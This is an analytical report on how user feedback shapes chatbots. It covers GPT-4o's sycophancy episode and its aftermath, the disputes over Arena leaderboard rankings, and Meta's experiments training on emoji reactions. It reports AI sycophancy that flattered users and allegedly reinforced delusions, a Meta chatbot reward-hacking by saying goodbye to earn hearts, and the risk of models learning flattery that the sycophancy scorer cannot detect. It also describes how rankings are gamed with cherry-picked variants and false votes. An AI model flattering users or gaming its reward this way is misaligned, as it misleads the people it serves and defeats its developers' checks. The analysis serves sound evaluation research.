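OpenAI could have settled the question by training eight versions of the same model, one for each way of including or leaving out thumbs feedback, memory and fresher data. Measuring sycophancy in all eight would show the effect of each change and whether some of them are harmful only together. OpenAI did test its April changes separately and found that each looked beneficial, but its required tests did not measure sycophancy. The results therefore don't rule out any of the changes, including the thumbs signal, as a cause of sycophancy.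 Researchers at Meta have since published measurements of a similar trade-off for emoji reactions.

Thumbs feedback probably contributed to the model's sycophancy, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much. There is stronger evidence that the A/B test misled OpenAI, because the company described its release decision directly. Whatever caused the sycophancy, users' reactions in the test did not reveal it, and OpenAI trusted those reactions over the people who had noticed something wrong.

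### What OpenAI promised, and what it did next

The two accounts contain a long list of commitments. The ones that bear most on user feedback were to:

- test for sycophancy before each release
- treat problems with personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- give more weight to spot checks by staff, and improve the A/B tests themselves
- let interested users try some models early and comment on them
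- give more weight to long-term satisfaction
- offer several personalities, and look for "democratic" ways to collect views on the default one
- announce even small changes in behavior

Three months after the rollback, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

The clearest change came in August 2025 with GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. This signal favors the blunt answer in the earlier example. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), GPT-5's fast version 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests on real conversations, the fast version was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o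 with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

These are large improvements, and the A/B tests now measured the problem that they had missed in April. But a model trained to lower a sycophancy score may learn to avoid only the sycophancy that the scoring system detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the model's release, praises the short-term improvement but warns that targeting visible flattery could eventually teach models a subtler kind. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether it used the same scoring system for training and testing. If it did, some of the measured improvement could be sycophancy that the system no longer detects.

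Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that tests by the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI updated the model again after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* estimates that the update made responses that fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less common, and it lists emotional reliance among the company's new tests. These results concern people in distress, a narrower issue than whether the chatbot flatters people in general.

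OpenAI also told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not become too powerful. It has not disclosed how much weight the feedback now gets. OpenAI continued to use such feedback in GPT-5, which includes a router that decides whether the fast or the reasoning model should answer. OpenAI trains the router continuously on measured correctness, which answers users prefer, and when users switch models.

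Some of the smaller promises are easier to check. ChatGPT users can now choose personalities such as "friendly" or "candid" and adjust the chatbot's warmth. OpenAI also announced a minor change to the tone of a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant. TechRadar quotes the announcement, which promised fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". A year earlier, the company had released the GPT-4o update without properly explaining its changes because it expected them to be subtle. Outsiders still can't easily tell whether the doubts of a few expert testers would now stop OpenAI from releasing a popular model.

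### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Many users soon complained that the less flattering GPT-5 was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that in October he promised a version of ChatGPT that would behave more like GPT-4o, and wrote that the chatbot should act like a friend only if the user wants that.

Commercial pressure pushed in the same direction. The Times reported that in October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got what they came for. It also tracks whether they return, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT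 is useful. HH had done well on that measure.

In December, within eight months of the rollback, Altman sent staff another memo as Google's models gained ground. Schechner and colleagues report that he told them to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and gave the top of Arena's leaderboard as an example of what to aim for. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on such signals and could now benefit from using them. By then, OpenAI had a direct test for sycophancy in place. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

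OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now offered the warmth and creativity people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not present the removal as a safety measure. The percentage is hard to interpret because free users had lost access to the model. If the figure covers everyone on ChatGPT, the share among people who could choose GPT-4o must have been higher. If the base were the 800 million weekly users that the Times reported in late 2025, 0.1% would be 800,000 people.

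The announcement also shows how a small group can influence a product through complaints alone. OpenAI attributed the temporary return of GPT-4o to feedback from "a subset" of its paying subscribers, and wrote that their comments directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In August 2025, four months after vocal users persuaded the company to make ChatGPT less flattering, other vocal users persuaded it to bring back some of the warmth. Nobody has published a comparison of either group with the hundreds of millions of users who did not comment.

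### GPT-4o in the courts

Lawsuits have raised similar questions about GPT-4o, though most concern much more than the April update. On November 6, 2025, lawyers filed seven suits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to the Japanese incident log *Remember Who Did What*, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them.

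State governments then sued too. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, names Altman and several OpenAI companies as defendants. On sycophancy, PPC Land reports, it quotes OpenAI's April 2025 admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The quotation helps Florida's case but adds nothing to what OpenAI had already published about the cause. Eight more states sued on October 14. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections for young users and would continue to improve them.

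The complaint's allegations present only one side. The most informative records may come from an investigation by 42 state attorneys general, who served OpenAI with a subpoena on June 12, 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the subpoena demands documents on user engagement, retention and "model sycophancy". If OpenAI compared versions of GPT-4o with and without the thumbs signal, the results could be among those documents.

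## Disputes over Arena rankings in 2025: private testing, unequal data and false votes

A ranking built from votes can mislead even if every voter is honest. The model that was scored may differ from the one people can use, or a company may have picked the best of many attempts. In 2025, critics documented both practices on Arena. Other researchers showed that relatively few votes could change the order at the top.

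### The Llama 4 that people voted on

On April 5, 2025, Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised Maverick with an Arena score of 1417, high enough for second place. The announcement credited this score to an "experimental chat version" but didn't explain how that version differed from the one people could download.

Testers soon noticed that Maverick behaved differently outside Arena, and Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) describes that version's answers as long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. With style control on, the experimental version fell from second to fifth. Arena then tested the released Maverick, which ranked 32nd on April 12. The Decoder cautioned that many models on the leaderboard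 had nearly equal scores, so a fall of 30 places can sound worse than it is.

Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference". In Meta's defense, Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customized versions, and the model's name on the site included the word "Experimental", as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, as saying in a later interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

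Nobody has shown that the votes for the experimental version were false. Visitors apparently liked its answers, but their votes were for a different model from the Maverick that Meta released to the public. A detailed survey of the voters would not have exposed the switch, though it might have helped determine whether people outside Arena would also have liked the experimental version.

### Counting the private tests

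Later that April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how companies test unreleased models on Arena under false names. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after one of Cohere's open models seemed to appear in too few battles.

Arena leaves private tests out of the data it publishes, so the team collected its own sample of 5,864 battles between January and March 2025. In each battle they asked the anonymous models who had trained them, a question that also causes Arena to discard the vote. On the main leaderboard they found 27 private models from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon, but none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks.

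These counts depend on the models identifying their makers correctly, and 14 models could not be identified. The sample also covers the weeks before the Llama 4 launch, when Meta had an unusually strong reason to test. But private testing was clearly common. LMArena itself counted more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models by 2025.

Singh and colleagues accused Arena of giving a few preferred companies this opportunity under an "unstated policy". LMArena rejected both parts of the charge in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies submit more because they build more. Arena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. These tests show that Cohere had access, but they don't show that smaller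 developers generally knew they could test privately, because Cohere had run no private tests before this study.

Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024) had also promised to publish how it selected models for battles. However, Arena then promised to state explicitly that every company may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear.

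### Why the best of several equal models scores too high

Suppose a company submits two copies of the same model, and chance makes each copy's score either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal probability. The company publishes the better score. That score is too low only if both copies were unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average error is

¾ × 10 − ¼ × 10 = 5 points too high

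With ten copies, the chance that all are unlucky is 1 in 1,024, so the published score is almost always 10 points too high. This happens even though every vote is sincere and no copy is better than any other.

Real errors vary in size and roughly follow a bell curve. With n votes against equally strong opponents and no ties, a model's score has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6 for 3,000. The table shows how far, on average, the best score among identical models would exceed their true strength.

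| Identical models tested | Excess with 1,000 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Arena's own simulation gave a similar result, a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The gain grows slowly with the number of models and shrinks as votes accumulate.

Singh and colleagues gave two much larger estimates, which conflict. They put the gain at about 100 points from ten variants in a summary of their findings, but at about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. By the bell-curve calculation, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second, both far more than chance would produce with 3,000 votes.

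In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and had mixed luck with real differences between variants. According to The Decoder, the researchers replied that it is unrealistic to assume all variants are equally good.

Both effects can occur together. Suppose a company tests ten variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, and voting adds a standard error of 6. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²) = 10 points, and the best one is about 15 points above average. About 10 of those points reflect voters' real preference for that variant, and the other 5 or so are luck and should disappear with new votes.

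The team also tried this on the real site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that their confidence intervals overlapped. The intervals were about 20 points either way, so chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that wide, so the voters probably preferred one variant, though the experiment can't show by how much.

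Arena complained that *The Leaderboard Illusion* omitted the confidence intervals and that its simulation didn't use the Bradley–Terry model. A later version of the paper includes the intervals and describes a Bradley–Terry simulation, but it still contains both conflicting estimates. Its NeurIPS abstract attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta.

Arena considers it a service to help companies find their best models, but its tests identify the best models for Arena's voters. If the variants differ mainly in tone or length, a company may only be finding the style that this audience likes. Information about the voters could help outsiders judge whether other people would make the same choice. To judge how much luck affected the winning variant's score, they would also need to know how many variants the company tried. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism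 of the Chatbot Arena*, asked for a footnote giving this number and the scores of the unreleased variants. He was disappointed that Arena's first replies did not address cherry-picking.

### Unequal shares of battles and data

Singh and colleagues also compared how often models appeared in battles. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of the sampled battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. These peaks come from small, noisy daily samples, so they tend to overstate the typical rates. Still, the researchers found no sign that Arena was using the sampling rule its founders had proposed, which favors pairs of models whose results are most uncertain.

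Arena answered that it shows the strongest models more often, whoever makes them. Appearing in fewer battles makes a model's score less certain but doesn't systematically lower it, as long as the site's reweighting works as intended. The data that companies collect may be the more lasting advantage.

The paper estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 models classed as fully open source received 8.9%. Arena objected that open models' true share was 40.9%, not 8.8%. Much of this disagreement is about which models count as open, because the paper's two open groups add up to 38.6%. If the other 119 models in the study were proprietary, the difference per model was real but smaller than the companies' totals suggest. Each proprietary model would have received an average of 0.52% of the data, compared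 with 0.36% for an open-weight model and 0.22% for a fully open one.

Access to data also depends on who runs the model. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could ask for only 20% of the data from its battles. Private tests bring in more prompts, and Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

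These inequalities come from Arena's rules for assigning battles and sharing data, so they would exist even if it published a full description of its voters.

### What a model gains from Arena data

Singh and colleagues tested how useful this data is by training three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. The versions differed only in the share of training examples drawn from Arena battles. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard.

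| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the "112%" gain in the paper's abstract. The researchers took the flat scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, as a sign that the benefit was specific to Arena. But MMLU doesn't test conversation, so the models may have improved at answering open-ended questions in general.

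Arena's main objection, that an AI judge is no substitute for human voters, is fair. The researchers point out that Arena-Hard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But that correlation comes from models built in many different ways, and it might be weaker among models trained specifically on this kind of data.

Some prompts repeat, which makes an advantage more plausible. In 197,217 single-exchange conversations that Arena sent to Cohere's models, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Dunlap and colleagues found that most prompts are new each day, which limits how much a company could gain by memorizing them, but the company could still learn what kinds of questions to expect and what kinds of answers win.

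In this case, describing the voters would help readers interpret the result by showing whose tastes the models are trained on, but it would not make the test independent of the training. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) criticizes Arena for not knowing its voters' demographics or education, but also warns about leaderboards run by companies with carefully chosen expert raters. Such a company may sell training data to the developers whose models it ranks.

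They simulated this with two AI models in place of the experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set. When judging the two copies, Claude preferred the one trained on its own answers 61% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 51% of the time. AI judges may be more biased toward their own style than people are, but the experiment shows that the choice of judge can change a ranking even when both judges act in good faith and their identities are known.

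### Models that left the ranking

Arena can't keep every old model in battles. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing by spring 2025, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Arena had removed 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open ones, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

An old score can become misleading if the questions change after a model leaves. In one simulation, four models competed on two kinds of task. Model B had a 90% chance of beating model D on the first task but only a 20% chance on the second. The first 1,000 battles were mostly on the first task and the next 1,000 mostly on the second. When D dropped out halfway, B and C ranked too high, while A and D ranked too low. D's early losses still counted, but it left before most of the battles on the task that suited it.

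Something like this could happen on Arena, where the mix of languages has changed a lot. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model with excellent Russian that was retired before this rise would have had little chance to benefit. With records of who voted, Arena could give more weight to a retired model's old votes from the kinds of people who later became more common, provided enough of them had voted at the time. It could already make a similar adjustment for language, which it records for each prompt.

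The researchers also warned that removing models from Arena could split the battles into separate groups, leaving no basis for ranking one group against another. The Bradley–Terry model can compare language models that never met, but only through shared opponents. In a simulation with seven models, limiting which pairs could meet put four of them in the wrong order. The paper doesn't show that Arena's records had split in this way.

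### What Arena changed

Arena accepted some of the criticism. It promised to mark retired models clearly and to label a released model's score as provisional if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel before the release. The label would stay until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes.

Arena's April 2026 rules go further in some ways. Any score from anonymous pre-release testing is now preliminary until the model receives enough fresh votes, no matter how many variants the company tested. A company that puts a model on Arena shortly before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. These requirements directly address the Llama 4 problem. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

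New votes reduce the error from selecting a lucky score, but more slowly if Arena pools them with the old votes. An 11-point error based on 3,000 votes would then still be about 7 points after 2,000 new votes. Using only the new votes would remove this error but make the score less precise.

Arena has not adopted the researchers' two most demanding proposals, which were to publish the score of every variant tested and to set a firm limit on private tests, such as three at a time. Companies can still test several variants and withdraw any of them before release, so readers can't tell how many variants a company tried before releasing a leading model. Arena also has a commercial interest in its relationships with model makers, because it later earned revenue from them.

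### Two votes out of 57,477

Even without private testing, the order at the top may depend on very little. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes they would have to remove from a dataset to change its leader. Trying every possible combination would take far too long, so they used a shortcut:

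1. Estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models.
2. Remove the votes that do the most to keep the leader ahead.
3. Recalculate all the scores exactly, and check whether the order has changed.

The last step ensures that any change they report is real, but the method may miss an even smaller set of votes that would have the same effect.

| Dataset | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of all votes |
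|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building websites) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (80 fixed questions, expert raters) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the Chatbot Arena data, an older set published by the platform, the top two models were versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released a few months apart. Both removed votes were losses by one of these versions to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

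By a rough calculation, removing one such upset raises the score of a model with about 5,000 votes by less than 0.2 points. If two upsets decide the order, the gap between the two models is well under half a point. The standard error of each score is 5 or 6 points, so it is sensible to treat the models as tied. The result doesn't mean that two votes could lift an average model to the top, or that removing two votes at random would usually matter.

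Arena's shared ranks allow for some of this uncertainty, but Huang and colleagues found that they could also be fragile, because a small change in the data can shift a confidence interval enough to turn a sole lead into a tie, or a tie into a sole lead. A company that advertises first place on a narrow lead is claiming more than the votes support.

The researchers suggest that expert raters and carefully designed questions made MT-bench more stable. The gap between its leaders, GPT-4 and an early Claude, may also have been wider, and they found that wide gaps generally make rankings harder to overturn. Rankings that don't depend on votes can also be fragile. In the basketball results the researchers tested, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

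GPT-5.1, which the researchers used as a judge, rated both decisive votes as unusual, but an unusual preference can be sincere. The researchers recommend asking voters how confident they are and filtering out prompts that provide little information about the models. Those steps could make each vote more informative, but neither they nor knowing more about the two voters would widen the gap between two nearly equal models.

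### Votes cast in bad faith

Some people may vote to help or harm a particular model. According to Huang and colleagues, a 2025 study by Min and colleagues found that adding a few hundred manipulated votes to about 1.7 million could significantly change the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking.

A few hundred votes can have this effect because they need to outweigh only the votes on the models they target. Suppose a model has won 1,500 of 3,000 battles against equally strong opponents. Another 300 false wins would raise its win rate from 50% to 54.5% and its rating by about 32 points. In Cohere's experiment, nine other models fell within a gap of 38 points. By contrast, 300 apathetic votes would on average leave the model's win rate at 50%.

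Another 2025 team, led by Yangsibo Huang and including Arena co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos, also found the ranking vulnerable to false votes. Their proposed defenses included requiring voters to log in, limiting how fast they can vote and detecting suspicious patterns. Singh and colleagues note that the site already used a test for automated visitors and limited votes from each network address. Neither study shows how many false votes the public ranking has contained.

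It would help most here for Arena to confirm that its voters are separate, real people. It could do this without learning their ages, jobs or countries, but even requiring a login could drive away some of the casual visitors who broaden the site's audience.

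## Meta's experiments with training on emoji reactions, 2024 to 2026

Meta has published something close to an experiment that isolates the effect of training on heart emojis. OpenAI has not published one for the thumbs signal it used on GPT-4o. In May 2025, weeks after the GPT-4o rollback, Han and colleagues described three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in how strongly training rewarded answers likely to get a heart. In March 2026, Nie and colleagues described 15 versions of another Meta chatbot, which they had also tried training on users' reactions.

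### Why Meta chose the heart

Meta had used emoji reactions before, to rank Facebook posts. In the late 2010s, its ranking software counted a reaction such as "love" or "angry" as five likes. Nieman Lab (2021), summarizing a Washington Post investigation, reports that Facebook's data scientists found posts with angry reactions disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. When the company eventually set the weight of "angry" to zero, users saw less misinformation and were as active as before.

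An angry face can mean that someone dislikes a post or shares the poster's anger. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was clearer, common enough to train on, and related to long-term satisfaction. They chose the heart, which users of the Meta AI assistant can add by pressing and holding an answer. Hearts are rare, but their total is still large because the assistant had more than 1 billion monthly users across Meta's apps, according to Fortune (2025).

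To check the link with long-term satisfaction, the team compared people's reactions on their first day with whether they were still using the assistant 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for other differences such as how many messages people sent on the first day. People whose share of answers with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of coming back. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

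These effects are small. If 30% of new users normally come back, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 31.6%. A 10-point increase is also huge for a reaction that 0.1% of messages receive. The most heavily trained version of the chatbot later raised the heart rate from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to return, that increase would raise the odds by only about 0.02%. The relationship may not be causal, since people who already like the assistant are probably more likely both to leave hearts and to come back. Hearts seem to identify satisfied users, but this analysis gives little reason to expect that earning more of them will make people return.

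### Predicting who will leave a heart

The team trained its reward model, P[Love], on one million labeled answers, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. An ordinary sample of that size would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so the team included 100,000. This inflates the model's scores, so they are more useful for ranking answers than as literal probabilities.

The researchers tested P[Love] on 5,000 later conversations. Given a random message with a heart and a random one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. The two messages usually come from different conversations, so a model can do well without judging either answer, for example by recognizing that one user was talking about a breakup and the other wanted a train timetable.

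Training a chatbot requires the harder skill of choosing the better of two answers to the same message. To test whether single ratings can teach this, the team took a public dataset from Anthropic in which people had compared pairs of answers. They kept one answer from each pair at random, labeled it good or bad, and trained a reward model on these answers. Its accuracy at picking the preferred answer in new pairs was only about 3% lower than a model trained on full pairs. The result is encouraging, but people had judged every answer in that dataset, whereas nobody had judged most of the messages without hearts.

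The strongest evidence for P[Love] comes from ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The team had each version answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged its P[Love] scores. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of heart reactions when real users tried each version in an A/B test. Because all ten versions answered the same prompts, differences in topic can't explain the differences in score. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still strong.

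Meta could therefore predict, before any user saw a new version, whether it would get more hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to block releases that would do worse, but only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They warn that the score would mainly favor a positive tone if used alone. They also found that long-term outcomes such as retention can be much harder to predict.

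### Three rewards and a live test

For the main experiment, the team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot with three reward models: a helpfulness model trained on expert annotators' comparisons of answers, a safety model trained on expert annotators' labels of harmful answers, and P[Love]. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. P[Love] had a weight of 0 in the "baseline" version, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" version. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it toward the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

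P[Love] couldn't have been used alone, partly because it penalized valid refusals. People seldom put a heart on an answer that refuses their request, even when refusing is right, so the reward model learned to give refusals low scores. The team tried filtering such cases out of the training data with a safety classifier, but this barely helped. They left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

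Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which received at least a million prompts. The heart counts in the table are approximate and assume that 0.1% of the baseline's answers got a heart.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
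| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version clearly earned more hearts, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 37% for the increase. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with an interval of about 1% to 19%, and amounts to roughly 97 extra hearts in a million prompts. These intervals treat every prompt as independent. If some people leave many hearts, the real uncertainty is larger, and the moderate version's gain might be due to chance.

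Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a score of zero has no special meaning on this scale, so the differences between scores are more informative. If the scores follow the same logistic formula as InstructGPT's reward model, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. By this estimate the average loss was modest, but answers to particular questions could have been much worse.

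### Why the chatbot learned to say goodbye

The most visible effect of the training was a more cheerful, bubbly tone with more exclamation marks. The average length of answers hardly changed, so people weren't simply rewarding longer ones. Among the most common uses, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The chatbot also began to end conversations for no reason. People often leave a heart as a friendly gesture when they finish a chat, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. Those hearts may have been thanks for the whole conversation, but the reward model learned that farewells predict hearts, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. In one example, it answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. In another, the aggressive version kept saying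 goodbye to a user who typed gibberish several times. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

This is a clear case of reward hacking, but the word "bye" explains little of the increase in hearts. If answers with "bye" get hearts at twice the usual rate, adding the word to another 2.1% of answers would raise the number of hearts by only about 2%. The friendlier tone probably explains much more of the increase.

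Shorter conversations may also have raised the heart rate, because it is a share of messages. If someone always leaves one heart at the end of a chat, and the chatbot ends the chat after eight answers instead of ten, the rate rises from 10% to 12.5% even though the person is no happier. Han and colleagues don't report how the three versions affected conversation length or retention, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from shorter conversations.

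The team dealt with this by trying several weights to see where the odd behavior became obvious. They saw no repeated goodbyes in the moderate version, which put less than a tenth of the total weight on P[Love], but its use of "bye" still nearly tripled. They also suggest rewarding a likely heart only if the answer scores well on helpfulness, which should rule out saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviors over different periods instead of a single reaction. A developer could then notice, for instance, that answers expected to earn hearts were also expected to end conversations early.

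### Whether users are better judges than experts

Han and colleagues argue for learning from users because annotators' priorities differ from those of everyday users. They argue that this gap matters more when a chatbot serves huge numbers of people with different goals and values. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from a related project at Meta, adds that annotators judge answers in artificial situations, without knowing what a person has asked for before or will need later.

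This argument is convincing for matters of taste, since users know best which tone they like. It is weaker when users can't check the answer. Han and colleagues found that P[Love] was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. In their system, expert annotators still judged helpfulness and safety. They also acknowledge that hearts are only a proxy for satisfaction. They don't say who leaves hearts or how many people do, so it is unclear how well those people represent the "everyday users" whom annotators supposedly misjudge.

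Tastes in tone also seem to vary between groups of users. Jin and colleagues had a language model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. It classed 84.5% as preferring serious, professional answers and 4.9% as preferring casual, friendly and humorous ones. These labels are a model's guesses, and WildChat users, who sought out free access to GPT models, may want different things from people chatting on Instagram. Still, training on heart reactions pushed Meta's chatbot toward a bubbly tone that many WildChat users would apparently dislike.

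Jin and colleagues prefer to learn from what people write. In WildChat, users retried a request with some feedback in 26.5% of their messages and expressed praise in only 1.25%. In the researchers' method, the chatbot uses a user's complaint to rewrite its answer and is then trained to prefer the rewrite. They tested this on math with simulated users who pointed out which step was wrong but didn't correct it. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users had an unrealistic advantage because their complaints came from a dataset in which people had already marked the errors.

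### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Nie and colleagues worked on AI Studio, where people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their paper, *CharacterFlywheel*, describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025. Meta compared each release with the version already in use in a one-week A/B test.

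The team aimed to increase engagement, which it measured as breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of test days on which a person used the characters. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among people who used them at all.

Depth can mislead on its own. Suppose one person sends 10 messages in a week and another sends 50, for an average of 30. If a new version drives the first person away, depth rises to 50 even though nobody is writing more. But breadth would fall, so it helps to look at both.

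The last two columns of the table show how often a reward model scored the new version's answers higher than the old version's, on prompts from real users and on prompts from internal testing.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
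| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions increased engagement, which is true of depth. Only six increased both depth and breadth, because version 8 had slightly lower breadth, and only four had statistically significant gains on both. Engagement still improved repeatedly, though some of the improvement came from new features rather than better conversation. Version 9 could make images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as that version's entire gain.

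### What went wrong with version 12

The main reward model was trained on the choices of paid annotators, who read real conversations or chatted with the characters, then picked the more engaging of two answers. According to this preference model, version 12 had a win rate of 70.7% on prompts from users, the highest of any release. But its win rate on internal prompts was only 43.7%, and in the A/B test, breadth stayed flat while depth fell by 2.9%.

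Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot too far. A reward model is most reliable for answers like those its annotators compared. Because reinforcement learning favors higher-scoring answers, it can lead the chatbot to unusual ones that the reward model overrates. The chatbot's scores then keep rising after its answers have stopped improving.

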